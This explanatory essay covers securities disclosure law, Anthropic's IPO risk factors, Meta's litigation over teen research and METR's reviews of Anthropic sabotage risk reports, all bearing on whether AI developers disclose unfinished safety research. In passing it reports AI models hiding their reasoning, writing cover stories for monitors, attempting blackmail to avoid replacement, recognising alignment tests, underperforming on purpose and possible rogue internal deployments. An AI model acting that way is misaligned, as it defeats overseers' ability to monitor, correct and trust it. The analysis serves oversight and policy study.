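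SEC rules require companies to report "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. The investment firm Moab argued that Macquarie had broken this rule, and that this was enough to win under Rule 10b-5. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that investors can sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over half-truths but not pure omissions. It compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving out required information.

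As Law360's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Moab Partners, L.P., et al* notes, the court left lower courts to decide what counts as a half-truth, which is often the hard part. If a developer says it "tests its models extensively", some readers might infer that the tests went well, while others would infer only that it ran them.

A company that sells shares to the public has a wider duty. It must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus that buyers read. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers both half-truths in the registration statement and the omission of any material fact "required to be stated therein". The disclosure rules require the company to discuss known uncertainties and the main risks of the investment. A finding likely to delay an important model could therefore belong in the prospectus even if the company had said nothing about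 that model's safety.

| | Rule 10b-5(b) | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appears | Anywhere, if it is connected with trading in the shares | The registration statement |
| Pure omissions | Investors can't sue over them | Investors can sue if a rule required the company to state the fact |
| State of mind | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care |
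| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the shares | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering |

The difference in state-of-mind requirements matters for large developers. Under section 11, Anthropic couldn't defend a false statement about its tests by showing that the people who wrote the prospectus didn't know about a contrary result.

### Unfinished drug studies in court

Drug companies have faced many of these suits, because their share prices depend on studies that investors can't see. The Ninth Circuit's *Schueneman v. Arena Pharm., Inc.* (2016) most resembles a safety case with a missing study. Arena was developing lorcaserin, a weight-loss pill, and had found tumours in rats that took it. Arena thought the drug caused them through a hormonal effect that wouldn't occur in people. The FDA initially let the human trials continue, but it demanded follow-up tests and regular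 reports, according to a case summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Carl Schwartz v. Arena Pharmaceuticals*.

In 2009, while this was going on, Arena told investors that "all the animal studies" completed so far supported its application, according to Mondaq's *Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals, Inc*. Investors heard about the rat study only in September 2010, when the FDA published documents for a meeting of its advisers, and Arena's shares fell about 40% in a day.

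Arena had an argument for its view of the science. Courthouse News reports that the advisers voted 9–5 against the drug, lorcaserin, but that independent pathologists later found Arena had counted too many tumours. The FDA approved the drug in 2012. A lower court had dismissed the investors' suit because it thought Arena merely disagreed with the FDA about the science.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived the suit. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that Arena had no duty to disclose everything about a drug it was still testing. Arena could have expressed confidence without mentioning the animal studies. But once it cited them as support, it had to disclose the study that worried the FDA. In *Ninth Circuit Smells a Rat*, Orrick interprets the decision as requiring such disclosure even if a company reasonably believes the regulator's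 concerns are unfounded.

The court decided only that the suit could go ahead, not that Arena had committed fraud. Concern about cancer returned in 2020, when the drug's owner withdrew it at the FDA's request after a large trial found cancer in 7.7% of patients taking it and 7.1% of those on a placebo. That small difference doesn't show that the rat study had predicted the human results, but it is a reason to be careful about calling a safety question settled.

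Khoja v. Orexigen, a 2018 Ninth Circuit case, concerned interim results from Orexigen's trial of whether its obesity drug Contrave harmed the heart. The trial was designed to count a set number of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. At a quarter of that number, 35 had occurred among patients on the drug and 59 among those on the placebo. The trial's plan required these figures to stay confidential, as is usual for interim data, but Orexigen published them in March 2015, and its shares rose sharply.

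By the halfway point, the totals were 90 and 102. The drug group had therefore done worse in the second batch, with 55 events against 43. Orexigen knew that the apparent benefit had faded but didn't mention this in its May quarterly report. A few days later, the trial's academic leaders announced the new figures and the shares fell.

The appeals court held that by promoting the early results, Orexigen had taken on a duty to disclose that they hadn't lasted. Serebrov (2018) reported in *Ninth Circuit gives shareholders another bite at Orexigen* that the ruling allowed for an amended complaint. If Orexigen had never published the early results, it would have had a much stronger argument for keeping the later ones confidential. An AI developer that announces good early results from its virus trial should therefore expect to report the bad ones too.

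A company isn't liable just because later results are worse. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit panel rejects claim that Nektar Therapeutics misled investors* describes a 2022 case in which a larger study of a cancer drug produced less promising results than an early one. The court held that the larger study didn't make the company's earlier praise misleading. Orexigen, by contrast, already had the worse figures when it reported to investors in May.

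Companies can also sometimes stay silent about a regulator's doubts. In Tongue v. Sanofi (2016), investors held a security that would pay out if the FDA approved Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug, by a set date. Sanofi and its subsidiary Genzyme were publicly optimistic but didn't disclose that the FDA had repeatedly criticised their trials, in which patients and their doctors knew who was taking the drug. When the FDA published its concerns in November 2013, the security lost more than half its value. The FDA approved Lemtrada a year later, after the deadline.

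The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suits. The companies had given an opinion about approval but hadn't claimed that the FDA was satisfied with the trials. Investors also knew how the trials were designed, and the FDA had said publicly that it preferred trials in which neither patients nor doctors know who gets the drug. The investors were sophisticated and could expect the FDA to raise objections during a drug review.

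Arena's investors could not have guessed from public information that the rats had developed tumours, and the company had made a factual claim about its animal studies. These two differences probably explain the results better than how serious each regulator's doubts were. They also suggest that if one of an AI developer's tests has gone badly, it is safer for the developer to say "we expect to release this model in spring" than "all our tests support releasing this model in spring".

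### Risks that have already happened

A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook told investors that people could improperly obtain and misuse its users' data, and that this could harm its business. It had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done this. When the press reported the full story in 2018, Facebook's shares fell.

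Facebook warned investors about the risk of improper access after such access had already occurred. It argued that the warning was accurate because the misuse hadn't yet harmed the business. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that investors could sue anyway, because the warning presented the risk as purely hypothetical and a reader could reasonably conclude that no improper access had occurred. The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the case without ruling on it.

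The decision therefore binds federal trial courts in California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, but not those elsewhere. The Sixth Circuit had taken a narrower view in an unpublished 2015 decision, reasoning that a risk warning to investors describes what might go wrong in the future, not the present.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement on October 26, 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company filed an amended version on November 2, priced its shares at $83 and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $81.3 billion.

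The filing gives 93 of its 335 pages to risks, by the count in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Several of them concern the limits of Anthropic's safety research:

- Anthropic can't guarantee that it will correctly identify which of a model's capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their goals or behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that Anthropic's ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".
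- Models increasingly do the company's safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine it.
- AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", in words quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

Anthropic also cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what autonomous AI can do unintentionally, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This makes it harder for an investor to argue that Anthropic presented such incidents as hypothetical.

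The warning about measuring alignment is more open to legal challenge. Five days after the listing, Axios published the account, described earlier, of internal models that hid their reasoning entirely or wrote cover stories for their monitors. If that account is accurate and staff knew about the behaviour before the offering, an investor could argue that Anthropic had described the loss of a safety technique as something that "may" happen when it had already happened. Anthropic could reply that it also told investors in that passage, in the present tense, that its models were getting better at concealment. A court would have to decide whether a reader of the passage would expect some concealment or the near-total concealment Axios described.

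IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic's filing presents "behaviour resembling blackmail" as a concern about advanced future systems. But in 2025, Anthropic published tests in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. Because investors could read about those tests, leaving them out of the filing probably didn't change the total mix of information. Omitting an unpublished case of a model trying blackmail during real work would be much more serious.

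NDTV Profit also describes a warning that someone might inadvertently disable Anthropic's safeguards. The company had already disclosed one such lapse, the missing bioweapon filters, in its August risk report, which again weakens any complaint about that lapse. If staff had found another before November and kept it private, the warning could mislead as Facebook's did.

Anthropic also said that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Under Omnicare, an investor can assume that those judgements have a reasonable basis. Staff disagreement alone wouldn't make the statement misleading, particularly since the filing acknowledges that people "within our organization" have raised concerns about catastrophic risk. The statement could be misleading if managers had released a model without seeing the test results, or against the advice of most of the people who tested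 it.

The company's later statements count too. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Courts often treat broad promises like this as too vague for investors to rely on. But an investor would have a better argument if, when he made the promise, the company was training a model that its own safety staff had asked it to stop training.

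The wider duty under section 11 could apply to the pause in general releases of new advanced models, which the press reported on November 30. If Anthropic knew before the offering that a pause was likely and would materially reduce its revenue, it may have had to disclose that as a known uncertainty. If it decided to pause afterwards because of new findings, the prospectus could still have been accurate when investors bought their shares.

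thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger quite a lot and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. Even if he is right, an investor would need to identify a particular false statement or missing fact. A reassuring tone isn't enough.

There was no sign of an investor lawsuit over the prospectus by early December. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions a suit by advocacy organisations alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. As Moran describes it, the suit is not about misleading shareholders.

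Investors also had little to gain from suing under section 11 at that point. Section 11 measures loss from the price an investor paid, capped at the offer price of $83. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* reported a share price of about $121 on December 3, so someone who had paid $83 had made a profit. Someone who bought at $121 could recover nothing under section 11 unless the price fell below $83.

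Later buyers may also be unable to sue under section 11, because the Supreme Court held in Slack Technologies v. Pirani (2023) that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares in the offering, but The Tech Portal reports that existing holders could sell about 3.6 billion others before the usual restrictions ended. Once these shares mix on the exchange, a buyer may not be able to tell whether theirs came from the offering. They could still sue under Rule 10b-5, but would have to prove intent or recklessness.

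Employees who own shares have a separate duty. Non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Under insider trading law, an employee who knows of a material unpublished finding must not trade on it, even if the company has said nothing on the subject. Companies usually bar staff from trading while such information is secret. When a safety researcher has alarming interim results, the company's lawyers therefore have a practical reason to ask whether those results are material.

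### Why the public gets only part of the benefit

The legal test is what matters to someone deciding whether to buy or sell shares, which can be very different from what matters to someone the model might harm. Suppose an unpublished study shows a one in 10,000 chance that a model will cause a disaster that kills a million people and bankrupts its $2 trillion developer. The expected loss to shareholders is $200 million, or 0.01% of the company's value, which an investor could reasonably ignore. But the expected loss to the public is 100 lives, and a regulator could reasonably refuse to allow the release.

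Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, however many people die, and some dangerous findings could even raise the share price. For example, a study showing that a model can do advanced biology without help may suggest a valuable product to investors but a possible weapon to a regulator. Chakravorti (2026) makes a related criticism in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He thinks Anthropic's prospectus needs a companion document on AI's risks to people other than investors.

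Timing also limits the protection. A public company must file quarterly and annual reports, but it has no general duty to announce every material finding immediately. Investors usually sue after the share price falls, which may be after the model has caused harm. Any compensation goes to people who traded the shares, and the company's current shareholders bear much of the cost. People hurt by the model would need a different kind of lawsuit.

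Private developers disclose less because they don't have to publish a prospectus or quarterly reports. Rule 10b-5 covers sales of their shares too, but outsiders have fewer statements to check. Public companies can reduce their legal risk by saying less about safety research, as developers can under SB 53's ban.

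## What are the reasons for keeping research out of a safety case?

A developer may leave research out of a safety case to protect itself, but there are also at least six reasons that a regulator or a member of the public would accept. Most of them are objections to publishing the research, and they are much weaker if it would only be shown in confidence to a regulator or an outside reviewer.

### Early results are often wrong

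Results from an unfinished study can be misleading. A small apparent increase in hospitalisations and deaths among people taking the diabetes drug Avandia had disappeared by the end of its trial, and so had much of the apparent benefit in Orexigen's early results. A developer that withdraws a useful model because of a chance result harms its users without making anyone safer.

Suppose 20% of novices in the virus trial succeed whether or not they have the model. With 40 volunteers in each group, the group with the model will still be ahead by ten percentage points or more about 16% of the time. With 100 in each group, that happens less than 5% of the time.

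But if the model is dangerous and raises the success rate to 40%, an early lead that large appears about 87% of the time, roughly five times as often as with a harmless model. A board that was 95% confident the model was harmless should lower its confidence to about 78%. The developer should therefore tell the board about the lead and how uncertain it is.

Waiting for confirmation could also take a very long time. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person coded it, but a developer that disclosed only independently confirmed results would probably disclose very little.

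The case for withholding early results is strongest for the public and the staff who run the trial, because knowing the figures could distort the rest of the trial, as in drug trials. A board or regulator can take the margin of error into account.

### Publication can help attackers or spoil a test

A detailed account of how a safeguard fails could help someone get past it. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use published details to evade the developer's monitoring.

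Publishing a test can also ruin it. Developers train models on text from the internet. If a test's questions end up in that text, a later model may pass because it has seen them, or behave well because it recognises the scenario. The developer then loses a tool that may have taken months to build, and its next safety case is weaker.

A developer can usually describe a finding without giving the method, though. A board needs to know that testers got past a filter, how often they succeeded and whether anyone has fixed the problem. The developer can tell the public the same things after the fix, as is common with software flaws. It can also publish a test's score, the number of questions and who wrote them, while keeping the questions private.

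Sharing sensitive details in confidence can also make a model safer. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found other weaknesses in non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, which helped the companies strengthen those safeguards.

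Someone still has to decide which findings are too dangerous to publish, and a developer has an interest in classifying embarrassing ones that way. Navaie proposes a four-level scale of disclosure and a procedure for settling disputes about what to disclose. Almost none of this is a reason to withhold a finding from a regulator with secure systems. But every extra reader adds some risk of a leak, so the most dangerous details may have to stay with a few people.

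### Trade secrets

If rivals can read a company's research for free, the company has less reason to fund that research. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a developer divides its computing power could reveal its strategy, and details about an internal model could reveal a new training run well before release. News of a large shift towards internal use might also push competitors to speed up their own AI research, which could harm the public as well as the company. Google DeepMind's six-month hold on "strategic" papers reflects similar commercial worries.

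However, a finding about danger usually reveals little about how to build the model. A competitor can't train a better model by learning that novices did well in the virus trial. When details are sensitive, Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish summaries, delay publication briefly, or share the details under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic, for instance, has said that its staff became about four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, but it hasn't published exactly how they use it.

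Charnock and colleagues concede that, even with these measures, a developer risks alarming a regulator. That risk is a poor reason for secrecy, because finding alarming practices is part of a regulator's job. Real trade secrets are a reason to keep research from competitors, and therefore from the public, but not from a regulator or reviewer who can keep them confidential.

### Too much to read

Haddon-Cave's complaint about padded safety cases also applies to lists of studies. Suppose a report describes 500 unfinished studies, five of which could change the decision. A board member who only has time to read 50, and picks them at random, will miss all five about 59% of the time.

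The developer can deal with this by sorting the studies. For each key claim, the safety case could name the unfinished studies most likely to overturn it and leave the rest in a searchable list. The virus case has three key claims, so naming those studies might take a page.

The developer decides which studies go in the main document, and could mention an unfavorable one only in the full list of research. A reviewer needs that list to check for this. The volume of research is therefore a good reason to keep most studies out of the main document, whoever reads it, but not to withhold the list from a reviewer.

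### Time taken from safety research

Few people can do this research, and models improve quickly, so a month of a good researcher's time may do more for safety than another paper. Suppose a team of 50 has 40 unpublished or unfinished studies a year. If one person needs two months to turn each into a publishable paper, the team loses 13% of its working time. If each study needs only a short entry giving its purpose, status and any alarming data, and an entry takes half a day, the loss is about 0.2%.

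A developer can also share documents it has already written. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions when METR reviewed the company's work on sabotage risk. Rough notes are easy to misread, so staff have to explain them, but this takes much less time than writing a paper.

Extra tests for a report can take more resources than writing it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some tests of internal models need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. They suggest reporting scores at each major model update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

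Unlike the need to protect trade secrets, the staff time needed to write up research is a reason not to disclose it even to a regulator. But this burden is a strong objection only to requiring polished papers and extra tests, and it can hardly justify leaving out a paragraph about a trial that might overturn a key claim.

### A duty to disclose may discourage research

A developer that has to disclose every bad result has a reason not to run studies that might produce one. Suppose a study costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious problem. Fixing the problem early would save the developer $20 million, so if it can keep the result private, the study is worth $3 million on average (20% of $20 million, minus the cost). Now suppose disclosure would cost it $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The study then loses $7 million on average, so a developer that cares only about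 money won't run it, and any problem it would have found stays in the model without the public knowing.

Bad publicity can have the same effect without a lawsuit. When Anthropic published its tests of blackmail by Claude, it drew headlines that a company would have avoided by never running such tests.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented recent example of a company limiting its own research. It studied how its products affected teenagers, and some of that research has become evidence against the company.

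### Meta's research on young users

State attorneys general began investigating Meta after The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, according to Education Week's *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026). In an October 2021 interview, a senior executive denied that the company had hidden research it commissioned.

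According to a plaintiffs' filing that Reuters reported in November 2025, a 2020 Meta study found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The plaintiffs say Meta called off further work and didn't publish the findings. Meta said it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. Outsiders would need to see the study's plan and data to judge which account is right.

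Other allegations concern advice from Meta's lawyers. Attorney-client privilege normally lets a company keep confidential legal advice out of court. Under the "crime-fraud exception", a company loses that protection if it sought the advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in Washington, DC, certain other serious misconduct.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia addressed the exception in her October 23, 2025 *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. She had read four documents dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced federal lawsuits over harm to young users. In two, researchers relayed lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those parts. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on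 harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice on obscuring its liability, and ordered it to hand over the documents. She did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

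Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal court had sworn statements from employees, which Williams had declined to consider. It found no evidence that Meta had destroyed the research, and the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state court held that lawyers may give confidential advice on the direction of future research and whether to publish it, as long as the company doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

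Varona (2026) reports in *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row* that Washington's highest court declined in July to overturn Williams's orders. Meta had to show a "clear and indisputable" right to have them overturned, so the decision doesn't settle whether Williams or the California judges were right. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the District then joined the August settlement between Meta and 47 states.

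That settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland in its second week. By then, jurors had heard about a July 2023 chat in which Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, complained that lawyers had cut data on teenagers' exposure to suicide and self-injury content from a presentation. The lawyers worried that executives who saw the figures might later have to testify about them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta's $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026). Fogu wrote that the figures "could change the outcome of the discussion", which is nearly the definition of a material finding. When the states' lawyers told Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about the cuts, he replied, "this is all news to me" (Law360's *'News To Me'*).

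Other cases have gone further. The table draws on *Meta reaches $16.68B settlement over social media harms to children*, Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, and DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta's $17B settlement*.

| Case | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|
| New Mexico | A jury found in March 2026 that Meta had misled consumers about safety and ordered it to pay $375 million; a judge added $567 million in August. Meta is challenging both |
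| One user, Los Angeles | A jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million in March; Meta is appealing |
| Kentucky school district | Meta and three other companies settled for a combined $27 million |
| States' federal case, Oakland | Meta settled on August 26 for about $12 billion over ten years, which could rise to about $17 billion, and denied wrongdoing |
| Tennessee, Nashville | The trial was still running in late August |
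| School district, Oakland | Trial due in February 2027 |

In the remaining federal cases, the plaintiffs asked the judge on November 13 to penalise Meta for allegedly misusing attorney-client privilege to withhold documents. They say that after a court-ordered review, Meta reversed its decision to withhold or redact about 93% of the documents it had re-examined so far (Lozano, *Meta Accused of Hiding Evidence in Teen Addiction Lawsuits, Faces Sanctions*, 2026). Meta says its lawyers acted in good faith and calls the request a litigation tactic. In March, it argued that the files it had released after an earlier review were a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million documents it had produced (Infobae, *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal*, 2026). The judge is due to hear arguments on December 14.

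### Did disclosure deter the research, or did secrecy suppress it?

The record partly supports the worry about deterrence. If the documents describe the advice accurately, Meta's lawyers wanted to limit research because investigators and plaintiffs might obtain it. Other companies may conclude from the size of the settlement that it is safer not to study their products at all.

But Meta's lawyers were worried about lawsuits, in which a court can order a company to hand over whatever research it has. None of the rulings describes a routine duty to report these studies to a regulator. Lawsuits gave Meta a reason to have less research on file, and nothing in the record suggests that it faced a penalty for studies it never ran. Because the research was secret, a regulator had no way to notice when the company narrowed a study or cut a figure, and at least one senior executive says he didn't know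 either.

The record is therefore better evidence that secrecy lets companies suppress research than that a duty to disclose deters them from doing it. The evidence is still limited, because the plaintiffs chose which documents to emphasise, most of the cases ended without a ruling on what Meta did with its research, and nobody can count the studies Meta would have started if it had worried less about disclosure.

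The rules for medicines and chemicals also suggest that whether reporting requirements deter research depends on what else the law requires. Drug companies keep running trials despite strict reporting rules because they can't sell a new drug without trials. American chemical companies must report signs of danger but don't have to search for them, so they have more reason not to look.

The Chamber makes a different argument, that companies may stop asking lawyers to comment on drafts if they can't count on confidentiality. Lawyers often have good reasons to comment, for example when a researcher presents one person's guess as the company's conclusion. This is a fair reason to protect the legal advice, but not the research itself. Even the California state court that sided with Meta let the plaintiffs comment on the research and on Meta's failure to publish it. An AI developer could likewise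 keep its lawyers' emails private and still include the research findings in its safety case.

Unlike most of the other reasons, deterrence can be an argument against telling a regulator, because the regulator can punish the company and plaintiffs may be able to obtain what the regulator receives. At Meta, data was apparently withheld even from executives because of the same fear. If an AI developer followed this reasoning, its board would approve a release without seeing the results most likely to change its mind.

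### Duties to investigate and legal safe harbours

A duty to investigate removes the advantage of not looking. In the earlier example, the developer saves $7 million by skipping the study, so it will run the study if the expected penalty for skipping it is higher than that. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $70 million, far above SB 53's maximum. A regulator could instead refuse to let the model go on sale without the study, as the FDA does with drugs.

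However, a regulator can only require tests it can describe. It could demand a virus trial, but not an experiment that nobody has thought of, and many surprising findings come from researchers following a hunch. A developer could also run the required trial with poorly written prompts and report an honest but uninformative null result. A duty to investigate therefore needs a standard for test quality, and preferably someone outside the company to check the tests.

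A legal safe harbour protects a company from certain penalties if it meets set conditions, such as reporting a bad result promptly and in full, which makes finding a problem less costly. If the safe harbour cut the cost of disclosure in the example from $50 million to $10 million, the study would be worth $1 million on average, and the developer would run it voluntarily. A safe harbour could also protect exploratory research that no regulator would know to require.

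Aviation has used this approach since the 1970s. American pilots can usually avoid a fine or suspension if they report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Similarly, courts generally can't use safety analyses that hospitals share with approved organisations, but patients can still obtain their original medical records.

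If a safe harbour covered all harm from a disclosed problem, an AI developer could report that its model helps novices make a virus, release it anyway and owe the victims nothing. A narrower rule could stop a court from treating a prompt report as an admission of fault, or cap the fine for a late one, while leaving the developer fully liable for releasing the model. It could also deny protection to a company that had narrowed or stopped a study to avoid a bad result, which would give the company's lawyers a reason not to interfere with the research.

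## Who should see the research: the public, a regulator or an outside reviewer?

Most reasons for keeping research secret are reasons not to publish it, so a developer can show different amounts of it to the public, a regulator and an outside reviewer.

Our developer left three things out of its safety case: a smaller virus trial in which the model helped novices, a second trial that is still running, and the red-teamers' doubt about their own testing. The public mainly needs to know that these exist and how much they weaken the conclusion. The developer can explain that in a paragraph that tells an attacker very little. A regulator needs the results of the smaller trial and the end date of the second, because it may want to delay the release or ask for more safeguards. An outside reviewer needs the prompts, the transcripts and a list of any other trials to judge whether the developer has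 understood its own evidence.

The public can check only the evidence that is disclosed to it. A regulator can demand documents and punish false answers, but may have too few specialists to interpret raw data. Outside reviewers often have the specialists, but they usually depend on the developer for access and can't stop a release.

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company gives outside reviewers deep access to information it considers too sensitive to publish, and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Readers then have to trust the reviewers. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and described how it did so, which gives readers some basis for deciding how much trust is reasonable.

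### What METR saw in 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was low. It had read the full text of Anthropic's report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier alignment tests.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. They were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of its internal research. METR judged them justified on balance, because the details could plausibly help competitors and publishing them would do little for safety or transparency.

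The status of internal research is close to what readers would need to know about pending studies. Anthropic marked each redaction, so readers of the public version could see that it had cut something, but they had to rely on METR's judgment that the missing text didn't matter much.

METR considered two of the redacted items material to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. The other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold both but had recommended a summary, and the final report stated that METR had received the information. However, METR couldn't directly verify the computing estimate, even though part of the argument rested on it.

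### A question about everything else

Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR needed to make. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it tested GPT-5.

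Most of the items concern specific ways test results could mislead. For example, METR asked whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and whether Anthropic had penalised it for writing about deception in its chain of thought. In one much broader item, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that, beyond what METR had already received, there was "no other information known about the model that researchers would consider essential" for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

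A reviewer can use this item to ask about research without knowing that it exists. If our developer confirmed a similar statement about biological risk while its staff knew about the smaller virus trial, it would probably be telling the reviewer something false, whereas without the question it would only have failed to mention the trial. The item could also cover interim results and unresolved doubts if researchers considered them essential.

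But "essential", like "decisive" in OpenAI's framework, is a stricter test than "material". The item also works only if whoever fills in the form knows what researchers elsewhere in the company have found. The public knows that METR asked the question, but METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers or even say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

### How a follow-up question changed the report

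One of Anthropic's answers needed correcting. METR had asked about training pressure on the chain of thought, meaning rewards or penalties that affect what a model writes in its reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without writing about it. Monitoring the model's reasoning would no longer show which had happened.

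Anthropic first answered that the training pressure had been negligible. METR asked for more detail, so Anthropic investigated and found evidence that it might not have been. Anthropic revised parts of its risk report and later used the public system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to describe how it had dealt with such pressure. METR's final review cites the pressure as one reason to doubt that Opus 4 would reveal misaligned goals in its reasoning. This doubt made METR slightly less confident in the overall conclusion but didn't reverse it.

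This is good evidence that outside review can improve a safety case. Anthropic had the relevant information in its records, but nobody had put it in the draft. Someone who read only the public version could hardly have asked the question, because the mistaken answer was in a private document. Even so, METR found the problem by asking Anthropic to look again, and it relied on Anthropic to report the result.

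METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic openly called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. If one in 20 relevant employees knew about an awkward result and would mention it, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 5% chance of revealing it, and 20 interviews would have about a 64% chance. Volunteers aren't a random sample, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

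Anthropic reviewed METR's text under a nondisclosure agreement before publication and made no changes. Earlier exchanges had more effect on what readers saw, because Anthropic fixed many of the problems METR raised. A previous version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three and nine. The corrections improved the risk report but also hid how many problems it had when Anthropic thought it was ready for review.

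### Two harsher reviews in 2026

METR dealt with that problem in 2026 by publishing two reviews of each document, one of the text it first received and one of the revised text. It told readers to rely on the first review.

In March, METR published its reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had access to the unredacted text and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that the model might recognise alignment tests and behave better during them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

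METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A board deciding whether to release the model could not have had that evidence, so METR's agreement with the conclusion doesn't show that the safety case was good enough at release.

The second case supports this more strongly. In May, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, but METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large speed-up in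 AI research before full automation.

Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no", which turned an absent result into evidence of safety. METR could spot the error because it could compare the summary with the answers.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence in the original section. It agreed only because of evidence that arrived after the release, including its own tests of the model.

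### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

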